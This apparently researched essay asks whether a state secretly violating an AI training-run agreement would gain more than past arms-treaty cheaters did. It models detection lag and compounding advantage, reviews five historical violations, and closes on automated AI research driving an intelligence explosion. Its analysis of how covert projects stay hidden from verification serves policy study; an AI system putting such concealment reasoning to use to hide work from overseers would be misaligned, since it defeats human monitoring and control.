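# Would secret cheating on an AI agreement pay more than cheating on weapons treaties did?

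## What decides whether secret cheating on an arms agreement pays?

An arms control agreement is a bargain between potential enemies, each of which accepts limits on the weapons it builds, tests, keeps or deploys. The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they called it an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy" and said it rests on enemies' shared interest in avoiding an unwanted war, spending less on the arms competition, and containing the violence if war comes.

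Some analysts would now extend the idea to AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through one version, in which the United States and China would declare every very large training run (the computation that produces an AI model) before starting it. A state could sign such an agreement and then break it in secret, as states have broken weapons treaties. A covert project is AI development that a state hides because an agreement it has joined forbids it. A few quantities determine whether such a project would justify its risk better than a hidden missile force did. They apply to any secret violation and are easiest to see with warheads.

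### Limits, violations and verification

Some arms agreements limit how many weapons each side may have. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the result as the first period since 1972 without a binding cap on American and Russian strategic weapons. Other agreements ban a class of weapon outright. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range.

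A treaty's terms do not always settle whether a country has violated it. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990, the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which had not signed the treaty, had some of these missiles (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Whether the Soviet Union had cheated depended on how one interpreted the treaty.

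Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is the gathering of data, from verification, which the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes as a political judgment on whether a party is complying. The data are never complete, partly because states do not want them to be. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough of a state's arming to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state. Political judgment shaped the 1963 talks on a full nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from seismology.

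### Why a rival's gain counts as a loss

Realism, a school of international relations theory, explains why that doubt matters so much. Realists see states as self-reliant competitors with no government above them, and hold that states care less about absolute gains than about relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. The Open University quotes two leading realists, Joseph Grieco and Kenneth Waltz. Grieco says states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" because their safety depends on those capabilities. Waltz says even the prospect of large gains for both sides will not make states cooperate while each fears how the other will use its added strength.

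Suppose two states agree to limit themselves to 1,500 warheads each, and one secretly builds more. The honest state still has its 1,500 warheads and the money it saved by not building more. It has lost nothing in absolute terms, but without knowing it, it has become weaker relative to the other state.

Not every theorist accepts the realist premise. According to *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 2014), neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about absolute gains and stress the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists assume that states care mainly about relative gains and stress conflict. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* argues that the fear of a rival gaining more impedes cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more than two competitors. An agreement between Washington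 and Beijing alone would therefore be close to the worst case for cooperation.

### Four quantities

The reward for secret cheating depends on how much strength each hidden year adds, on the detection lag (the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by other parties), on how much of the gain rivals can cancel after discovery, and on the penalty. For a violator that adds strength at a steady rate, a rough formula joins them:

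net reward = (yearly gain × years of detection lag) × (1 − share cancelled) − penalty

In 2010 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made a similar calculation for Russia and saw little for it to gain by cheating on New START. Economic pressure was likely to shrink the Russian arsenal with or without the treaty, and a state whose forces are below the limits can openly and legally build more. Secretly stockpiling spare warheads would not have benefited either party much.

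Inspectors are more likely to detect cheating on warhead limits when there is more of it. Under New START, American inspectors could count the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads and the inspectors picked at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile in the first year and a 96% chance within three years. If only one missile in fifty did, the chances would fall to 18% and 45%. A violator that cheats less can therefore stay hidden longer, but it also gains less. Real inspections gave less clear evidence than this calculation implies, because the treaty let missiles of one type carry different numbers of warheads. The U.S. Senate committee accepted that a single wrong count might prove nothing.

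The committee gave most weight to how the United States could respond after discovering a violation. The United States planned to deploy its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry and store the rest, so it could "upload" them quickly. If Russia hid 200 extra warheads and the United States then loaded 200 of its own, that would cancel nearly all of Russia's gain, and Russia would still have to pay for its warheads and bear the penalty for cheating.

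The penalty is the hardest of the four to predict. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) lists an injured state's possible responses, from inaction and accommodation through diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions to military action. As Ikle (1960) pointed out in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the risk of detection deters only a violator who expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. The State Department told the Senate that if Russia cheated on New START, it would face "financial and international political costs", and the United States would add warheads to its deployed forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) scorns that assurance. It argues that Russia broke several of the treaty's provisions for years, and the central limits for at least part of the time, without the department ever announcing a significant violation.

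Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, wrote that the main sanction of any arms control agreement is that each side expects the other to abstain only as long as it abstains itself. A side caught cheating therefore loses the other's restraint, even if diplomats lack the resolve to punish it. How much this hurts the cheat depends on how much the restraint was worth and how far ahead the cheat has got by then.

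### Militarily significant violations and timely warning

No inspection system finds everything, so governments needed a rule for how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, gave the classic version while defending the INF Treaty in December 1987. In his address, kept in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections at any time and any place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee against that, and Washington did not want to grant Soviet inspectors the same right. Verification had the narrower job of showing whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if so, revealing it in time for a response.

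Nitze dismissed a few hidden missiles because their owners could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. The following month he told senators that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and "with steadily decreasing reliability" (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). In the formula, this means the yearly gain from an old hidden missile can be negative. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, testified similarly that one weapon or several could be hidden, but "It is not possible to hide an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

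Critics also doubted the Soviets' declared count. Senator Jesse Helms cited military intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets might have up to 300 medium-range missiles beyond the 650 they had declared. Nitze answered that the declared figures generally fell within the range of American estimates. If Helms was right, the Soviets could have been hiding nearly a third of their medium-range missiles, far too many to dismiss.

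In another statement to the Foreign Relations Committee, Nitze said the response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". By this standard, a verification regime passes if it discovers cheating early enough for the response to leave the violator with no net gain. The committee later complained that his definition left out deterrence, the hope that a state that expects to be caught will not cheat at all, though his 1987 address had included it.

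How large a violation must be to matter depends on military doctrine. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling reasoned from the number of missiles a state needs to have left after a first strike to punish the attacker. By that logic, extra missiles on the other side matter when they would reduce the survivors below this number. His 1960 essay gives a cruder example, in which each side feels reasonably secure until its enemy has twice as many missiles, though he warned that no real weapons allow such a simple calculation. In the 1980s SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traced two American verification standards to such differences in doctrine. The "adequate" standard of the 1960s and 1970s reflected a belief that small changes in the balance between large arsenals mean little, while the later "effective" standard reflected a belief that even marginal superiority has value.

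Schelling observed that cheating also has greater consequences when arsenals are small. In the New START debate, a senator argued that cheating equal to half of a small arsenal might have been only a tenth of the larger one that preceded it (Congressional Record, 2010). Two hundred hidden warheads would be about 3% of the 6,000 that the first START treaty allowed, and 13% of New START's 1,550. If the cheater's rival had disarmed completely, those 200 would be the only warheads on either side.

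Timely warning means discovery early enough for other parties to cancel the violator's gain. They must be able to detect the violation and respond before the violator reaches a significant advantage. In its *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011), the White House certified that the United States would have timely warning of any Russian preparation for breakout, a fast move from compliance to a forbidden capability. Daley applies this older standard to AI and finds it strict, because the forbidden product is a file that its owner can copy, so discovery after a model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

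### A steady gain and a compounding one

Two simple models show how much depends on the way the hidden gain grows. Both are illustrations with invented numbers, not forecasts.

A bounded advantage is a gain from cheating that has a ceiling or grows only in proportion to effort. If two states have 1,500 warheads each and one secretly adds 50 a year, after four years it has 200 more than its rival, or about 13%. A compounding advantage is a gain that speeds up its own growth, so the gap to rivals widens. If a covert project starts with one tenth of its rival's capability and doubles it every year while the rival stays at an agreed limit, it reaches parity after 3.3 years and tenfold superiority after 6.6. If each doubling takes three years instead, it reaches those points after 10 and 20 years.

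| Years hidden | Warheads: cheater's strength relative to rival | Compounding, doubling every year | Compounding, doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 26 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 102 | 1.0 |

The secret warhead program would take 30 years to reach Schelling's 2-to-1 threshold. The compounding project would take 4.3 years if it doubles yearly and 13 years at the slower growth rate. If rivals need two years to respond, they have 28 years to discover the warheads in time, but only a little over two years to discover the faster project. Each additional year's delay in detection adds 50 warheads to the secret stockpile, but doubles what the faster project has accumulated.

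The compounding project is also worth less at the start. It is behind its rival for the first three years, and a state that backs out or is caught during that time gains nothing. This early weakness still creates a problem for Nitze's test. With yearly doubling, the project goes from half its rival's capability to twice that capability in two years, compared with six years if doubling takes three. Under yearly doubling, inspectors who respond only to violations that are already significant would therefore have hardly any time left.

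Both models depend on how fast the cheater's capability grows relative to its rivals'. The ratio of the cheater's capability to a rival's grows at the cheater's growth rate minus the rival's. If both double their capability every year, a covert project that starts at one tenth of the rival's level stays at one tenth. If the project still doubles every year but the rival doubles every two, the project reaches parity in 6.6 years, compared with 3.3 if the rival makes no progress. An agreement that the others obey holds their growth near zero, so the cheater gains on them at nearly its full growth rate. Fast progress in AI is therefore not enough to make cheating worthwhile. The covert project has to outpace whatever its rivals are still doing, including what the agreement permits. Whether AI that does AI research could make it grow that fast is a separate and disputed question.

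A rival that discovers 200 hidden warheads can restore the balance by building 200 of its own. But if it discovers a compounding project and resumes growth at the same rate as the cheater, the ratio of the cheater's capability to its own stays where it was at discovery. After three years of yearly doubling, that ratio is 0.8, so the rival is still ahead. After five years it is 3.2, and the rival can catch up only by growing faster than the cheater or by making the cheater slow down.

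## What did states that broke arms agreements in secret gain?

Governments have secretly broken enough arms agreements to compare these simple models with real events. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) covers four well-documented cases: Germany under the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. The Soviet biological weapons program belongs with them because it was so large and stayed hidden for so long. For each case, the useful facts are what the state hid, for how long, what it gained and how the episode ended.

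### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against missiles. The United States reasoned that neither side would want to strike first if the other could still devastate it in reply. Each side could keep up to 100 interceptor launchers at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

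A state could build interceptors and launchers in secret and store them, but a nationwide defense also needs large radars to track incoming warheads. According to Koch and colleagues, such a Soviet radar took five to seven years to build and was too big to hide from satellites. A forbidden radar would therefore give years of warning before a breakout. Under the treaty, both countries could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory and facing outward. A radar in that position can see an attack coming, but Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that it cannot follow warheads over the country's interior or guide interceptors to them.

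In July 1983, American intelligence agencies found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, so both its position and direction broke the treaty. The Soviet leadership had reportedly approved it in 1979. Construction probably began in 1981 or 1982, so it probably went undetected for a year or more, even though the taller of its two main buildings eventually reached about 270 feet.

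The Soviet Union apparently built its Krasnoyarsk radar where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade it in order to save money. Soviet planners wanted to close a gap in their early-warning coverage to the northeast, but a legal site near Norilsk in the far north had permafrost, harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, who wrote that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". Soviet officials expected the United States to find the radar and treat it as a minor technical breach. Their cover story was that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. This was hard to believe because the radar faced the horizon, and a space-tracking radar would have pointed upward.

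American agencies agreed that the radar broke the treaty but disagreed about its purpose. In 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Pentagon officials thought its location was ideal for directing interceptors. The White House argued that the radar and other Soviet activities together suggested that the Soviets might be preparing a nationwide missile defense, which could encourage them to take more risks in a crisis. For example, the Soviet Union had moved parts of an ABM system to a forbidden location at Gomel and was improving air defense missiles that might also work against ballistic missiles.

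Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military significance. They say it was unsuited to directing interceptors and, even if it had been suited, could not have contributed meaningfully to the defense of Soviet territory. The United States would not have needed to do anything specific to deny Moscow the benefit. Three members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 largely agreed that the radar could not direct a missile defense. Arms Control Wonk points out that large radars are also easy to destroy in wartime. The evidence for a modest gain is stronger. A finished radar would have given the Soviet Union better warning of an attack from one direction, for less money than a radar at the legal site.

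The Soviet Union never finished the radar. Moscow first offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain. It then offered to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the treaty, and finally proposed an international space center on the site. Washington insisted on complete dismantling. American officials reportedly warned that while the radar remained, the Senate might not approve START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons then under negotiation. In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions.

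The United States did little else to punish the violation. In March 1987, President Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. However, Podvig and Woolf note that the radar violation gave his administration an argument against critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for an American national missile defense that the Soviet Union strongly opposed. Cheating may therefore have left the Soviet Union worse off relative to the United States.

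### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The United States had renounced its offensive program in 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to continue its own. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two generations of Soviet work. The first, dating from about 1928, used naturally occurring germs. The second began around 1972 and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons.

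Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with several major research institutes and about 40 other facilities. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had 20,000-liter fermenters. Managers hid the purpose of the work from most employees. At Vector, a virus institute with a staff of about 4,200, only about 30 people were cleared to know that the program was offensive.

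The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Western governments became suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials denied any violation and outsiders had no right to inspect. Strong evidence came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to end.

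It is hard to identify anything Moscow gained from its secret biological weapons program. The armed forces stockpiled only first-generation agents, and the genetically modified ones were not ready until about 1990, when political events were already undermining the program. The known delivery systems were bomblets and spray tanks for aircraft. In a war, these weapons could have killed huge numbers of people, but so could the thousands of nuclear warheads the Soviet Union already had. They were also useless for deterrence, since a government cannot threaten its enemies with a weapon it denies having.

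This judgment is uncertain because the records are still secret. According to Zilinskas, the scientists who later described the Soviet program lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. Outsiders therefore do not know when or against whom the Soviet military planned to use the weapons. Some of the research aimed to produce germs that could resist antibiotics or overcome vaccines. An enemy could answer 200 hidden warheads by loading 200 of its own, but to answer a new germ it would have had to identify the germ and find a treatment, perhaps during an epidemic. The program might therefore have given the Soviet Union a considerable advantage if there had been a war.

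Soviet biologists gained more clearly than the Soviet state did. Zilinskas writes that the country's biology lagged behind the West's, and that scientists used military arguments to bring genetic engineering into the Soviet Union. The expertise may also have outlived the program. Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders, and he thinks they could become the basis for a third generation of weapons.

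### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq renounced nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the reactors and other facilities Iraq declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear center, but the declared areas occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, according to an IAEA account of the inspections. Iraq also had a secret uranium enrichment program, which it expected to produce large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s, and a site at Al Atheer for work on the weapon itself. Inspectors gained much wider access after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq described Al Atheer as a materials production center until October 1991, when it admitted the weapons work there, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

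Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Routine inspections gave no timely warning, and inspectors uncovered its secret nuclear program only because Iraq had started and lost a war. If Saddam Hussein had waited to invade until he had a nuclear weapon, he might have gained a great deal from cheating in secret.

Iraq's chemical weapons affected its war with Iran, but not because they were secret. Iraqi records show that the country used about 2,500 tons of mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran between 1980 and 1988. The American-led Iraq Survey Group interrogated Saddam Hussein and other former leaders about the value of such weapons. Its report, *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), says Saddam believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives and that his unconventional weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from going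 beyond the liberation of Kuwait in 1991. Both benefits, if real, depended on his enemies knowing or suspecting that he had the weapons.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. Economic sanctions remained in place. In April 1991, Iraq declared 53 missiles and some chemical weapons, but falsely denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons program.

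That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, which left it unable to prove that they were gone. For example, it later said that it had made 157 biological bombs, but the Survey Group, which was free to search the country after the 2003 invasion, could conclude only that Iraq had destroyed at least 132.

Iraq still tried to preserve the ability to make weapons. Between 1992 and 1994, it greatly expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that it claimed made pesticides and protein. After Hussein Kamel, a lieutenant general who knew about the weapons programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq released a large amount of information it had been hiding. Al Hakam's equipment and buildings had been destroyed under UN supervision by the end of 1996. In a January 2003 statement published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA said it had dismantled the nuclear program by the time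 its inspectors left in December 1998. A later report, IAEA (2003), repeated the agency's finding that there was no sign that Iraq retained any physical capability to produce significant amounts of bomb material.

Iraq's remaining asset was knowledge, and it lost much of that over time. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to restart a nuclear weapons program had declined steadily after 1991. In 2003, Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, but the group found no credible sign that it had resumed making chemical weapons. Missile expertise survived better because the UN permitted short-range missiles, which kept engineers employed and factories running. Iraq had plans or designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometers but produced none of them.

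These remnants did Iraq great harm. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), its leaders were trapped because new admissions made an end to sanctions unlikely, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995. Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide, according to the notice for the Belfer Center's seminar *Cheater's Dilemma*. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that Iraq had destroyed about 12 years earlier.

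### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

Germany is a harder case for the view that cheaters gain little. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited its army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, military aircraft and the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time. Germany had played no part in the negotiations and signed because refusing would have risked invasion. Most Germans considered the terms illegitimate.

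The German army began evading the Treaty of Versailles at once. It replaced the General Staff with a "Troops Office" that did the same work. The officers assigned to help the inspectors obstructed them, and Germans nearly always learned of surprise inspections in advance. From 1925, designers from the arms company Krupp worked under a false name to develop eight types of artillery and several tanks, which they called light, medium and heavy tractors. Lufthansa, the state airline founded in 1926, provided cover for air force training and testing.

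Other work took place abroad. The aircraft manufacturer Tony Fokker smuggled a factory to the Netherlands. He risked little, because the Allies would probably have closed it if it had stayed in Germany. Foreign shipyards built German-designed submarines, and Finland, Spain and Turkey let German crews test them at sea. Some of this work evaded the treaty without breaking it, because the treaty did not explicitly ban German companies from making weapons in other countries.

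Germany's most important foreign sites were in the Soviet Union. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk, where all the German aircraft manufacturers tested their prototypes. The German and Soviet armies also ran a tank testing center at Kazan and, as Zilinskas describes, trained together with chemical weapons at Tomka, near the Volga. The Germans learned Soviet ideas about dive bombers and paratroops.

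Germany's secret violations gave it a great deal of knowledge but few weapons. Koch and colleagues judge that no single violation of the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together they laid the foundations for the rearmament of the 1930s. The small legal army became a highly trained core around which Germany could build a larger one. By 1934, the parts for 12 submarines were at the Kiel naval base, ready for assembly. When Hitler decided to rearm, Germany already had designs, instructors and experienced crews that would otherwise have taken years to acquire.

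Hitler kept rearmament secret for his first two years in power while greatly expanding it. He built up the air force under civilian cover, and Krupp was to deliver 750 tanks by March 1935. That month he publicly renounced the Versailles treaty's military limits, introduced conscription and announced an army of 500,000 men, five times the treaty limit. Most of the growth in Germany's military strength had to happen in the open, because the country could train hundreds of pilots in secret but could not conscript, house and equip half a million soldiers without anyone noticing.

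It also required the Allies to do nothing. In the early 1920s, Germany quickly complied with many British and French demands when the two countries threatened to occupy its territory. They later stopped making such threats, although they knew about much of the cheating. In December 1924, the Allied inspectors reported that Germany was rebuilding its General Staff, training volunteers and keeping too much equipment. The Allies still withdrew troops from the northern Rhineland about a year later, and disbanded the inspectorate in early 1927. In December 1926, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the violations in parliament. The Allies already knew everything in the speech except Germany's cooperation with the Soviet Union, and they took no action over that either.

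Other governments responded no more firmly once Germany's rearmament was public. In June 1935, Britain agreed that Germany could have a navy with 35% of the British fleet's tonnage. The agreement legitimized the submarines Germany had built in violation of the Treaty of Versailles.

Secretly evading the Treaty of Versailles had by itself given Germany little military strength, as events in March 1936 showed. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty required Germany to keep demilitarized, they were too few and too poorly equipped to resist a serious attack. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that French or British military action would have succeeded quickly. Germany had by then spent about 15 years evading the treaty in secret and one year rearming in public. The Allies held back partly because they greatly overestimated German strength. Hitler encouraged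 this mistake, and Germany, which had used secrecy before 1935 to hide its preparations, now used it to hide how weak it still was.

The secret work still made Germany's later growth faster, but a head start can be valuable without compounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can add 10 divisions a year once it rearms openly, and that secret preparation saves it three years. After four years it will have 30 more divisions than it would have had without the preparation, and after eight years the difference will still be 30.

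Germany's know-how was probably worth more than that, because experienced instructors can train new instructors, who then train others. This lets an army expand faster each year, at least for a time. But the process needs large numbers of recruits, and Germany could not call them up in secret, so its know-how could contribute to rapid growth only once it was expanding the army openly.

### North Korea

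North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, but put off the inspections agreement that the treaty required. It signed after the United States decided in 1991 to withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea. According to Koch and colleagues, it began violating the agreement immediately. The resulting crisis ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would receive energy and economic aid if it kept its nuclear commitments.

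In 2002 the United States learned that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment program, and the deal collapsed. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. In 2017 it tested two missiles of intercontinental range, then in September conducted its sixth nuclear test, of a device it said was a hydrogen bomb.

Other countries had plenty of warning about North Korea. Its first violations caused a crisis more than a decade before its first nuclear test, and the United States discovered its enrichment program four years before the test. Secrecy helped North Korea start the program, but it had been openly outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than three years when it tested a weapon. Its rivals failed to stop it because they had no effective response that they were willing to use. The United States tried sanctions, negotiations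 and concessions without success, and a military attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, the South Korean capital.

Building a first nuclear weapon brings a different kind of gain from adding a few warheads to a large arsenal. Adding 50 warheads to 1,500 barely changes the destruction a country can threaten. But a country with none cannot threaten nuclear retaliation, and building even a handful may make attacking it unacceptably dangerous. Most of the gain therefore comes when the country gets its first weapons, and a program that stops just short of that may put the country in danger without any gain.

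The fate of other countries supports this view. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that was still under construction. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then had enough highly enriched uranium for 10 nuclear weapons if it enriched the material further, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). No country has made a comparable attack on North Korea since its first nuclear test, but none did in the decades before the test either, when North Korea already had its artillery and an alliance with China. The bomb strengthened an already considerable deterrent, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

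North Korea's gain has lasted, though it has brought UN sanctions since 2006. Rivals would also now find it very hard to reverse. Before 2006, an attack on North Korea's nuclear facilities risked a conventional war, and now it also risks nuclear retaliation. The first weapons therefore help protect the facilities that make more of them, but they do not make those facilities work faster. The size of the arsenal still depends on how much bomb material North Korea can produce each year.

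### Violations that nobody discovered

Other governments eventually discovered all five of these violations. Any cheating that nobody discovered is missing from the record. Koch and colleagues consider a related objection, that their sample is skewed because every case in it involves noncompliance. They answer that very few arms control agreements of the past century were never violated, and conclude that a determined violator is difficult, perhaps nearly impossible, to deter. Their answer does not address undiscovered violations.

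How the known cases came to light suggests that undiscovered ones could be important. Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological program from defectors and then from the government that replaced the Soviet one, and about Iraq's nuclear program because Iraq lost a war. Israel found and destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, but the IAEA could not settle its questions about the wider program until after Bashar al-Assad lost power in late 2024. Murphy reports that in September 2026 the agency confirmed that the destroyed building had been a reactor, that Syria had made fuel for it, and that Syria had about 73 metric tons of undeclared uranium metal. A government that stays in power, wins its wars and keeps its scientists at home might hide such programs indefinitely, so the known record probably makes concealment look harder than it is.

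Violations that were never discovered are less likely to include very large gains. A state that had secretly become strong enough to dominate its rivals would probably have used that strength by now, or threatened to, and its rivals would have found out. The undiscovered cases are more likely to include unused stockpiles and stored designs, whose value is untested. They probably also include failed programs that governments quietly abandoned, and counting those would lower the average gain from cheating.

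Governments can also suspect violations that are not happening. Before the 2003 invasion, most Western intelligence agencies believed that Iraq still had banned weapons, so a list of violations drawn up in 2002 would have included an arsenal that did not exist.

### Three kinds of gain

The smallest gains were limited additions to strength the violator already had. The Krasnoyarsk radar would have slightly improved the Soviet Union's existing early-warning network. The Soviet biological arsenal, as far as outsiders know, added another means of mass killing to a much larger nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union's rivals remained secure even though they did not discover these violations at once.

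Stored know-how can be worth much more, but only if the state later gets to use it. Germany could use its know-how because the Allies let it rearm, but Iraq never got the chance, and its nuclear expertise decayed under sanctions and inspections.

A state that secretly crosses a threshold, such as building its first nuclear weapon, gains a lot at once. North Korea's nuclear weapons gave it a lasting deterrent, and Iraq might have obtained one too if it had not invaded Kuwait when it did. Warning of this kind of cheating is timely only if it comes before the state has a usable weapon, however small the program looks.

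None of the four states in these five cases gained a compounding advantage while it was still cheating in secret. German know-how came closest, but Germany needed open conscription and mass production to turn it into rapid growth. North Korea's bomb protected further production without speeding it up. None of the hidden products did the work of making more and better versions of itself. A covert AI project would differ from all five cases if its models could do that work.

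| Case | How long others failed to discover it | What the violator gained | Kind of gain | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A year or more | Nothing, since the radar never operated | Limited addition (if completed) | The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 14 years after the ban took effect | A large arsenal with no known political benefit | Limited addition and stored know-how | A defector exposed it in 1989; Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 |
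| Iraq | Nuclear program until 1991; parts of its weapons programs until 1995 | Expertise that mostly decayed | Stored know-how | Inspections, sanctions and the 2003 invasion |
| Germany | Up to 15 years, though the Allies knew of much of it | Designs and trained personnel for later rearmament | Stored know-how | Hitler openly renounced the limits in 1935 |
| North Korea | Less than three years for the first violations; until 2002 for enrichment | A lasting nuclear deterrent | Threshold crossed | It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006 |

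## Can AI that does AI research make a lead grow by itself?

AI research is largely writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results, and AI models already do much of that work. A developer can put its best model to work on AI research, use the results to build a model that is more capable or cheaper to run, and then hand the research to the new model. The same computers then do more research, so the next improvement may come sooner.

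The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, writing that a machine of superhuman intelligence could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but dispute its certainty. Progress can slow down even while the loop operates if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research needs something that AI cannot supply.

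Economists later turned the argument into conditions they could check against data. They started from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, which relates technological progress to the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model to AI. They assumed AI had taken over all AI research and asked whether progress would then accelerate without additional chips, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion.

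*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that software matters most in the short run because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper also estimates the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that models as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop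 serving customers to use all of that capacity.

### When progress speeds up

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and R for research effort. The standard model is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, and if it is lower, some of the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

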